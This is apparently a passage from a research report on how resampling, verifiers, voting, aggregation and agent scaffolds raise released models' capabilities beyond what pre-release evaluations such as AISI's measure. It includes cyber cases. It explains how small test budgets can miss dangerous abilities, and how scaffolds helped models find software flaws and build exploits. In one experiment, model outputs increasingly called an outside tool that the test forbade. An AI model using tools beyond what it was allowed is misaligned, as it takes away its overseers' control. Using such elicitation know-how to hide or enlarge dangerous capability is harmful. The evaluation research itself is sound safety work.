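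The power law therefore describes a collection of tasks. A user usually cares about one task, and if its *p* is above zero, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

### Recognising the right answer

A user with 100 different answers, one of them correct, still has to identify the correct one. Pass@k doesn't measure whether the user can do this, so it counts towards effective capability only when the user has a way to pick out a correct answer and the resources to use it. Otherwise, pass@k is an upper bound on what a user can get by choosing among the attempts.

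Chen and colleagues measured the difference using a version of Codex with extra training. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and unit tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the program the model had given the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%, so this method achieved only about a sixth of the gain seen with unit tests.

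Choosing the right attempt gets harder as correct answers become rarer. On competition mathematics with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Brown and colleagues found at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems after 100 attempts and for 98.4% after 10,000. When they selected answers by voting, a trained scoring model, or a combination of the two, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. *ScaleDiag* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that locate items on a computer screen. Perfect selection among eight attempts would add 5.1 to 11.0 points to accuracy, while choosing the most central of the eight positions changed it by −1.4 to +0.3 points.

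A verifier closes this gap if it makes no mistakes. Proof checkers come close for formal mathematics. Unit tests are less reliable because they cover only some of what a program should do, and even a small error rate matters when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction *f* of wrong ones. If the user takes the first answer it accepts, the chance that this answer is correct is:

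*p / (p + (1 − p) f)*

With *p* = 1% and *f* = 1%, this is about 50%. The expression doesn't include the number of attempts, so making more attempts can't raise its value. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) credits Stroebl and colleagues with showing that verifier errors in this way limit the gain from resampling.

A second check that also errs 1% of the time, independently of the first, would raise the chance to 99%. Running the same unit tests again would help little, because a wrong program that passed once will usually pass again. Users therefore have to divide their compute between attempts and checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) measures a verifier's errors, including how much repeated checks share the same mistakes, and then chooses the numbers of attempts and checks together.

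Verifiers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 competitive-programming problems rejected at least one solution that the benchmark listed as correct. This error usually does less harm than accepting wrong answers. If a verifier rejects half of the correct answers at random, the user needs about twice as many attempts.

### Majority vote

Without a verifier, a user can pick the answer that appears most often. This works well when the model's mistakes are spread across many different answers. For example, the user will pick a correct answer that appears in 20% of attempts if no wrong answer appears in more than 10%.

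Majority voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 30% of the time. A vote over 100 attempts picks the correct answer only about one time in nine, and a vote over 1,000 does so less than once in 10,000. A user with a verifier would have a 97% chance of success with ten attempts.

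Bay and Yearick show that voting has a general limit. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so accuracy approaches the share of problems where that answer is correct. In their data for the small Llama model, a single attempt solved about 27% of the 500 problems. Voting reached 45% after about 64 attempts and then barely improved, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct answer among 256 attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better on grade-school problems. Voting levelled off at 87%, and every problem had at least one correct attempt.

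*When More Sampling Hurts* reports that voting over more samples lowers accuracy on individual problems with a common wrong answer. Accuracy on the benchmark as a whole levelled off because gains on other problems offset these losses. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly. Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so a user can't simply count matching programs.

### A model as judge

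A model can also judge its own attempts. This might work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and a judge can use the reasoning in each attempt, while a vote counts only final answers. Buvanesh and colleagues tested the idea with two small open models on mathematics, programming and puzzles. Each model produced 128 attempts per problem and then scored them repeatedly. Scoring attempts in random groups of four worked better than scoring them one at a time, but accuracy still levelled off, on average, 14.3 points below pass@128.

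To find out why, they examined pairs made up of one correct and one incorrect attempt. If *q* is the probability that the judge fails to rank the correct attempt higher, then:

*q = q² + q(1 − q)*

The first term is squared bias, which measures consistent error, and the second is variance, which measures inconsistency. Averaging more scores makes the ranking more consistent, which pushes *q* towards 0 or 1. The variance disappears, but pairs that the judge consistently gets wrong stay wrong. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias accounts for 91% to 99% of the ranking error once the judge has used a lot of compute. More judging fails for much the same reason as more voting, which is that repetition reinforces whatever the model already tends to choose.

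Stronger models have the same problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks, its accuracy levelled off about nine points below pass@8. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues reduced the bias by using a different model as the judge, which makes sense if different models tend to make different mistakes.

Judging methods are also improving. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) averages all the grades a judge model could give, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the single grade it outputs. This distinguishes attempts more finely and requires no further training, so users can apply it to any model that exposes those probabilities.

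### Recursive self-aggregation

All the methods so far return one of the original attempts. But an attempt with a wrong final answer may contain useful steps, and two flawed attempts may have different flaws. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, developed a method that combines attempts. In their main experiments, it works as follows:

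1. The model makes 16 independent attempts at the problem.
2. The software draws 16 random groups of four from these attempts. An attempt can appear in several groups.
3. For each group, the model receives the problem and the four attempts, with an instruction to write an improved solution. This produces 16 new solutions, which replace the old ones.
4. The software repeats the grouping and rewriting for about ten rounds, then returns one of the final 16 solutions at random.

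The method relies on the model to keep sound steps and drop faulty ones as it rewrites, so that good reasoning spreads through the 16 solutions. It uses no verifier or explicit score. Choosing each group of four at random helps keep the solutions varied for longer than showing the model the same four every time.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared the method with others on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. Voting and self-judging used the same number of generated solutions, about 160 per problem:

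| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Judging its own attempts | 48.2% | 32.8% | 50.9% | 46.2% |
| Revising one answer repeatedly | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 68.3% | 35.0% | – | 48.2% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

HMMT is another mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SuperGPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The AIME and HMMT sets have only 30 problems each, so aggregation's lead over voting is about one and a half problems on AIME and nearly four on HMMT. Voting did slightly better on SuperGPQA, where the fixed options make votes easy to count, though the gap is only eight questions in 1,000. The comparison somewhat favors aggregation because the model must read four earlier solutions for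 each rewrite, which uses extra tokens.

The method also raised the score of a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. That beat Google's high-effort Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost.

It is less clear why aggregation works. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) points out that higher accuracy alone can't show whether a model combines the attempts or just solves the problem again. Venkatraman and colleagues found that accuracy approached the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 current solutions was correct, and they treated that share as an upper limit. A model could exceed this limit by combining partial solutions into an answer that none of them contained, but the finding suggests that aggregation mostly spreads correct answers that already exist.

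Aggregation can spread errors too. When Buvanesh and colleagues increased the number of solutions per round from 8 to 128 on programming problems, final accuracy fell by six points despite about 16 times the compute. On one problem, 5.8% of the first solutions tried to call an outside tool, which the test didn't allow, and after ten rounds 40% did. Having the model score the solutions and discard the worse half after each round raised accuracy on that problem from 40% to 87%, and larger pools then helped across the benchmark. *ODSA* (2026) replaces the fixed schedule with a coordinating model that decides when to make a new attempt, combine existing ones or check a candidate answer.

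Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was already available when Venkatraman and colleagues published their method, which raised the model's effective capability without changing its weights. Goemans and colleagues cite this case because the small model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort.

### How a small test can miss a usable ability

Suppose a released model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. OpenAI's tests of o1 allowed twelve attempts per hacking exercise, and such a model would fail all twelve 89% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues gave models very large token budgets but made only five runs per task in each condition. The same model would fail all five 95% of the time, and even a model with a 45% chance would fail all five about once in 20 tests.

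A user who can check each result and make up to 500 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of success. At $2 per attempt, this would cost at most $1,000, and about $200 on average because the user can stop at the first success.

Testing many tasks makes it less likely that testers see no successes, but the result can still be misleading. With 100 tasks like this one and five runs each, they would expect about five successes and report a score of 1%, which looks reassuringly low. They would expect the same score if the model could always do one of the tasks and never the other 99, in which case repeated attempts would add nothing.

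The calculation assumes that failed attempts do little harm. Someone testing a program on their own computer can fail 499 times without consequence, but an attack on a live network might alert its defenders on the first attempt, and a failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and weeks of work. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts also tend to help less on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment than on plain question answering.

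But users can do much better than the formula suggests if they can check partial progress. Consider a task with five stages, each of which succeeds 10% of the time. A complete run succeeds once in 100,000 tries on average. A user who can check each stage and save the result needs an average of ten tries per stage, or 50 in all. Without a reliable check, the model can judge its own partial work, but the gains are smaller. Buvanesh and colleagues had a model score its unfinished solutions every 2,048 tokens and drop the worst quarter. This improved accuracy on programming problems by ten points over the best earlier search method they tested, though accuracy still fell short of pass@k.

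## Agent scaffolds built after release

Scaffolds can check and save partial results automatically. Anyone with access to a model can write a scaffold for it, so outsiders sometimes get better results from a released model than its developer did.

### The parts of a scaffold

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, also called a scaffold. The harness runs tools, writes the prompts and controls when the model is called again.

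Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a large scaffold that the internet infrastructure company used to search its own software for security flaws. Cloudflare had first tried an ordinary coding agent. In a 100,000-line repository, one session usefully covered perhaps a thousandth of what needed checking before the context window filled and compaction risked losing earlier findings.

The scaffold starts with a planner, an agent that reads the code, writes a document explaining how the system fits together, and queues narrow tasks. About fifty workers then run at once. Each looks for one kind of flaw in one area and can run code to test suspected flaws. A separate checker tries to disprove the workers' findings. It has a different prompt and cannot report findings of its own. The planner's document and the list of confirmed findings serve as memory. Workers also flag areas they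 covered poorly, and the software puts those back in the queue.

A hypothetical job with 50 tasks shows how much compute each part uses. The planner and each worker call the model 100 times, and the checker calls it 40 times per task. Each call adds 1,000 tokens to that agent's history, and the model rereads the whole history every time. Every worker call also includes a 10,000-token copy of the planner's notes, and a fifth of the tasks need a second try.

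| Part | Weakness of the bare model | Tokens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Wanders when the task is broad | 5 million |
| Workers with tools | Follows one idea at a time and speculates without testing | 250 million |
| Checker | Reports flaws whether or not there are any, and overlooks its own errors | 40 million |
| Shared notes | Loses earlier findings and can't see what other agents know | 50 million |
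| Retries | Drifts towards kinds of flaw it has already found | 70 million |

The total is about 415 million tokens, most of it rereading, but splitting the job still greatly reduces token use. A single agent making the workers' 5,000 calls in one history without compaction would read about 12.5 billion tokens, fifty times as many as the workers do.

Communication between agents also uses many tokens. If 50 workers each reread 10,000 tokens of notes 100 times, they process 50 million tokens. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message at twice its length even when an agent reads it only once, because both writing and reading it use tokens. The context window limits how many reports one agent can combine. A million-token window holds at most 100 reports of 10,000 tokens each, so a very large team needs intermediate layers of agents to merge results.

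Cloudflare presents its design as lessons from use. It reports no experiment that removes one part at a time, so each part's contribution is uncertain.

### Why released models keep gaining from scaffolds

A new scaffold adds a method to *M(t)* and raises effective capability if that method outperforms everything users could already do for the same money. Developers look for good scaffolds before release, but Goemans and colleagues point out that developers may not find the best one. Outsiders have far more time and many more kinds of task to try. Once someone publishes a scaffold's design, others can copy it, even if the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Cloudflare's description of its scaffold is detailed enough for another company to imitate. Models can now also do part of the engineering. Cloudflare used Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model it was testing, to improve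 the model's own scaffold.

A scaffold written for one model usually runs on the next. Goemans and colleagues expect simple aids, such as basic tools, to matter less as models improve, and complex scaffolds to matter more. But Kim and colleagues found that the benefits of using several agents were concentrated in weaker models and harder settings, and shrank or even reversed as the underlying model improved (cited in Tran and Kiela, 2026, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*).

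Both views can be true if a scaffold's benefit depends on the difficulty of the task. A strong model gains little from a scaffold on a task it already does well alone, but the scaffold may let it complete a hard task where a weaker model would get stuck. Cloudflare saw something like this when it ran Mythos Preview and other frontier models in its scaffold. The other models found a fair number of the same bugs, but tended to stop before showing that an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview often went on to combine several minor bugs into a working demonstration.

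### Scores that outsiders reached

Poetiq, a small AI company, provides the clearest case with an independent check. On 20 November 2025, it announced a scaffold for ARC-AGI-2, the set of abstract visual puzzles. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the benchmark, verified the result, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) compared it with Google's own high-effort mode:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
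|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | 54% | about $31 |

ARC Prize classifies the scaffold as a refinement loop, in which the model proposes candidate solutions, the software tests them, and the model uses the results to write better ones. This method suits ARC puzzles because each comes with a few solved examples. If a candidate program fails to reproduce the examples, it is wrong, and the software can show the model where. A program that fits every example may still fail on the actual question.

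The scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points at about 38 times the cost. Poetiq reported a similar improvement when it used the scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, for about $60 per task. According to The Decoder, it later reported 75% with GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort, without adjusting the scaffold for that model. Those are the company's own figures, and the 75% doesn't come from the private test set that ARC Prize uses for official scores.

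These results may not generalise far beyond the puzzles. ARC Prize noted that the refinement scaffolds it had seen were specific to their domain. It also found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code without being given it, which suggests that the model was trained on a lot of ARC data. That training could inflate every score in the table, but it doesn't easily explain a 23-point difference between two runs of the same weights.

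A loop of this kind can work wherever software can score the result. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built one called autoresearch to speed up the training of a small language model. As Schmid explains in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, an agent edits a single file of training code and runs a short experiment, and the software keeps the edit only if the score improves. The record of past experiments serves as the agent's memory. The agent's own weights stay fixed because it is trying to improve a separate model.

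In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had run 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, but together the improvements cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is weaker evidence than Poetiq's because there was no developer's score to compare the result with. Schmid also notes that it wasn't a controlled study, so a simpler automatic search might have found some of the same improvements.

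### Older public models and the flaws that Mythos found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, citing the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. The announcement described several flaws that the model had found and software makers had since fixed. Within weeks, security companies were testing whether models already on the market could find the same flaws.

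Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The model first planned how to divide a file into pieces, and the software then started a separate agent on each piece. The models had three tries at each of five cases. Both found the flaws in the operating system FreeBSD and the cryptography library Botan every time. Opus 4.6 also found one in the operating system OpenBSD every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. On the other two cases, both models had only partial success. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

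Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) seems to contradict this. Semgrep asked five models, including the same two, to find the vulnerability in a whole file, using a plain prompt. In eight tests per model, none correctly identified either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. The results improved sharply when Semgrep supplied only the function containing the flaw. Opus 4.6 gave a complete account of the OpenBSD flaw once and a mostly complete one seven times.

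The scaffold probably explains much of the difference, because Vidoc's agents also looked at one small piece at a time. But Vidoc used dozens of agents on a file where Semgrep used one prompt, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold's design from the effect of extra compute. The companies also scored answers differently. Both started from a file known to contain a serious flaw, whereas a real search has to choose among thousands of files and sort through false alarms. Semgrep argues that finding a known flaw means little without counting the false alarms.

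Fort went further in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, claiming that small open models could recover much of Mythos Preview's analysis and that the advantage lies in the system around the model. Semgrep objected that these tests described the flaw to the models too precisely. AISLE (Fort's company), Vidoc and Semgrep all sell security tools, so each has a reason to emphasize the system around the model.

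Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws separately from the evidence on exploiting them. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so extra spending could account for much of the rise. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI scanners had already examined. It was further ahead at turning flaws into working attacks, where it beat the previous trend by about seven months, and earlier models rarely managed the hardest kind of attack. Older models in good scaffolds therefore seem to have matched part of what Mythos Preview could find, but not its ability to build exploits.

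### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers were trying to measure the value of scaffolds well before these cases. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores higher once someone adds a scaffold. If an unaided model would need training compute *C′* to reach that higher score, then:

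*compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C*

A gain of 5 means that the scaffold helped as much as training with five times the compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They went through published results, looking for cases where a smaller model with some enhancement beat a larger one without it, which usually gave them only a lower bound. Most of the techniques they examined had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Some involved further training, so they changed the weights. These did not change the weights of the model doing the task:

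| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches over solutions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | about 80 times |
| Trained verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

The general prediction that people would keep finding ways to improve finished models with little extra compute has held up well, but the individual numbers have not. Developers now train models to reason step by step, so prompting them to do it adds much less than it did in 2023. Goemans and colleagues also observe that standard tools and prompting methods are now widespread and no longer raise a model's capability above what its tests measure. The unit has also become harder to use because it relies on training compute being a good proxy for capability.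 Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training, and two models trained with the same total compute can differ widely in capability.

Another limitation is that the gain doesn't account for the extra inference compute a technique uses, which Davidson and colleagues list separately. Forethought's rough exchange rate is that ten times the inference compute is worth about five times the pre-training compute. At that rate, 80 times the inference compute would be worth about 21 times the training compute, and 200 times about 41. Both figures exceed the lower bounds in the table, so LATS and the verifier may have gained no more than would be expected from the extra inference compute alone. The calculation is only suggestive, because the true gains could be higher than the bounds and models in 2023 used extra tokens less effectively than the reasoning models the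 rate describes.

### Separating better design from higher spending

If a scaffold's gain comes from using more inference compute, testers could have found it before release by giving their existing methods a larger compute budget. No amount of compute would have revealed a gain that came from a design nobody had yet invented.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown groups scaffolds and multi-agent methods with longer chains of thought as ways to improve performance by using more inference compute. Brown thinks single scores obscure how performance rises with compute. On this view, many surprising scaffold results come from differences in compute budget and would not be surprising if testers plotted success against compute.

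Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, offers a way to check. Let *p₁* be the score of a single attempt, *p₂* the score of a multi-agent scaffold that spends budget *B*, and *f(B)* the best score that the same model could reach for *B* without any agent reading another's work. Then:

*p₂ − p₁ = [ p₂ − f(B) ] + [ f(B) − p₁ ]*

The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of spending. Nobody can measure *f(B)* exactly, because a better method may exist, but any simple baseline that uses no more than *B* gives a lower bound.

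Whether debate appears to help depends on what it is compared with. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark in a study by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt scored 67.0% on average and a debate among five copies scored 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over the copies' five initial answers scored 74.7%, so the debate itself lowered the average score by about three points.

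That comparison was even generous to debate, because the vote used fewer tokens. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers before replying. If *r* is the share of a single attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, the debate costs as much as this many independent attempts:

*k = KT + (T − 1) K (K − 1) r*

With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, *k* is 20, so an equal-compute comparison would be between the debate and a vote over 20 attempts, not five.

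Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found the same pattern. Of 123 multi-agent results that beat a single attempt, 53 lost their advantage when compared with repeated sampling. When the comparison was with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the simpler method did better on average in eight of the nine studies, and multiple agents did better in the other.

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts, using four models from three families. The single agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. At 500 thinking tokens, it averaged 39.0%, against 38.0% for debate, the best multi-agent design. The multi-agent designs had an advantage, because the limit didn't cover the tokens that agents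 spent reading one another's messages.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. A message that one agent writes from its context can't contain more information about the right answer than the context did, and may contain less. An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with the original context. But the argument assumes that a single agent can have all the evidence and use it perfectly. Real models lose track of details in long or cluttered text. Cloudflare's workers each read a different part of a code base too large for any one context window, and they learn new facts by running programs. The matched tests mostly used short questions without tools, so they are weak evidence against scaffolds of that kind.

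Compute is harder to match between systems on longer tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that matched average reasoning tokens and the maximum number of iterations, but the single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the multi-agent system took 27.7. The newer, stricter protocol gives the whole system one allowance of output tokens, including hidden reasoning, warns the system when the allowance runs low, and ends the task when it runs out.

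There is still good evidence that design matters. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi credits a scaffold's design only if the scaffold beats a baseline that used at least as many resources. Measured in dollars, Poetiq's scaffold meets that standard against Deep Think, which cost two and a half times as much per puzzle and scored nine points lower. A stronger test would also compare it with plain Gemini 3 Pro making repeated attempts at a total cost of $31 per puzzle. Semgrep found that using conventional software to select suspicious code before prompting the model consistently worked better than giving the same prompt with a whole file. In the programming experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, a small change to the judging stage turned a loss into a gain at no extra cost.

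Good scaffold design may matter most when the budget is small. *AgentBalance* (2025) compares multi-agent systems at equal token costs on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its own design scored 71.9% at the smallest budget, ten points ahead of the next system listed, but led by only 1.3 points at the largest. Part of that lead comes from choosing which models to use as agents, which someone working with a single released model can't do.

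## Which tasks gain from more compute, and where the gains stop

Comparing methods at equal compute budgets shows whether one beats another. To find out how far extra compute can improve a model on different kinds of task, researchers have to keep the method fixed and raise the budget well past the usual limits. McFadyen and colleagues did this at AISI and found that some scores were still rising when the token budget ran out, while others had stopped rising long before.

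### The AISI experiment

The main part of the study covers six models, three successive releases from each of two developers: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. The oldest came out in May 2025 and the newest in March 2026. Each model attempted five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tools | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line jobs | Yes | Unit tests |
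| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 changes to real software | Yes | Unit tests |
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | Yes | A checking program |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions from many fields | No | An AI judge |
| HealthBench | 100 hard medical conversations | No | An AI judge using doctors' marking schemes |

The researchers also reused AISI data from two hacking suites, which covered a partly different set of models and allowed up to 100 million tokens per run.

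Every model worked in the same simple loop of taking an action and seeing the result. On the main benchmarks, a run could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote, and compaction kept the history within the context window. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each answer, the software prompted it to refine its work or try something substantially different. Models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, so the software ended a run when an AI judge decided that three or more answers in a row were essentially the same.

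In half the runs, the software only confirmed that it had saved each answer. In the other half, it showed the model whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned) and ended the run after the first fully correct answer. Each model ran five times per task under each condition.

McFadyen and colleagues turned these runs into capability curves. For run *i*, let *sᵢ* be the best score among its answers, which is 0 or 1 except on HealthBench, where answers can earn partial credit. Let *κᵢ* be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve is the average over all *N* runs:

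*S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t)*

The last factor equals 1 if the run reached its best score within *t* tokens, and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs therefore also gives the result for every smaller limit, provided the models would have worked the same way under that limit.

This measure is generous because it counts a right answer even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, and a user without a verifier might never know which answer to keep. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and no change on SWE-Bench Pro.

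To judge whether a curve had flattened by the end of the tested range, the researchers measured the growth over the last doubling of the budget:

*g = [ S(cap) − S(cap/2) ] / log₁₀ 2*

With *S* in percent, *g* is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a value below 1 counts as a plateau. Because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. That is a small difference to detect with so few runs. On a 100-task benchmark, each curve for one model and one condition uses 500 runs, so two successes during the last doubling are enough to count as continued growth. On FrontierMath, which has only 60 runs per curve, one is enough.

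### Gains beyond the usual limits

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own limit with the score at the highest limit that published evaluations typically use. Some benchmarks normally limit time or the number of turns, so the researchers converted those limits to tokens using their own runs. The last column here divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two limits:

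| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Experiment's limit | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

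The FrontierMath gain is only about one and a half problems out of 12, and the newer models may have seen some of those problems in training. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied between models by nearly as much as the average gains.

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, although the researchers describe it as a benchmark with little left to gain. Its token limit rose by only 37%, compared with a tenfold rise for FrontierMath, but the two benchmarks gained at similar rates per tenfold increase in tokens. The TerminalBench range is too short to support a forecast, but it is no evidence of a plateau. AISI also reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, so most of that gain came below the highest usual limits. A tester who chose a limit near the bottom of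 the usual range for TerminalBench, about 930,000 tokens, would have missed that gain.

The other curves varied more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model flattened before 64,000 tokens, but five of the six flattened before 5 million when they received no feedback. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and on HealthBench all six models had flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. Most curves for the hacking suites were still rising at the cap.

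Newer models generally got more from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. Using regressions, they estimate that the share of tasks within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro between the oldest and newest models. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. The newest models needed about a third fewer output tokens than the oldest to solve a TerminalBench task, but there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

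### One long run or ten short ones

A user with a fixed budget can put all of it into one run or divide it among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared these choices by splitting a total budget *B* into *k* independent runs of *B/k* tokens each and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. At the experiment's limits, the results were:

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, a tenth of the budget each | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
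|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting a token budget across ten runs works better than one long run only when each run gets enough tokens to make useful progress. Answering a question without tools takes few tokens, so splitting helps even when the budget is small. An agent repairing software may use hundreds of thousands of tokens reading code before it changes anything, and each of the ten shorter runs has to repeat that reading.

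The HealthBench figure is probably inflated. For this comparison, the researchers counted any answer scoring above 0.38 as a success, but their AI judge's scores differed from those of two stronger judges with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Taking the best of ten runs favors answers that the judge scored too high, so the errors don't cancel out as the researchers argue, even if scores are too high as often as they are too low. If every answer to a question deserved 0.2 and the errors were independent, at least one of ten would pass 0.38 about 92% of the time. The real effect is smaller because answers to the same question share some of the error. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because the judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

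Splitting compute across several short runs instead of one long run helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six models, the newer model gained less from splitting in 13 pairs on TerminalBench and in ten on SWE-Bench Pro, where the pattern was weakest. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves fewer for extra runs to solve. They also seem better at building on what they have already found, which a fresh run discards.

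A developer who tests a new model with many short attempts because that worked well for the previous model may underestimate what the new one can do.

### Why some tasks keep gaining

AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes. This fits how models have changed over time as well as how tasks differ. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many older agents plateaued quickly because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long stretches.

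If checking matters, telling a model whether its answer is right should help most where the model can't find out by itself. Comparing results with and without feedback partly tests this. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models have no tools, feedback raised the average gain beyond the usual limit from 8.3 to 15.5 points. On FrontierMath, where they can run code, feedback raised it only from 11.4 to 11.9 points. Feedback made no real difference on TerminalBench and did little on HealthBench, where models saw their total score but not which of the doctors' criteria they had missed.

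Few users could obtain the larger gain on Humanity's Last Exam, because it depends on telling the model whether its answer is correct, and someone who can do that for an expert question usually doesn't need to ask it. McFadyen and colleagues say this kind of feedback is most realistic where a verifier already exists, such as for checking that code works or that a formal proof is valid.

SWE-Bench Pro fits the explanation less well. Models can run code on this benchmark, yet nearly doubling a 16-million-token limit added almost nothing. Part of the reason may be that a program can run without doing everything its users need. Feedback raised the gain from repeated submissions from 12.7 to 16.0 points, so the models' own checks were missing some problems. But most of the benefit came within three or four submissions, after which the models produced few new approaches.

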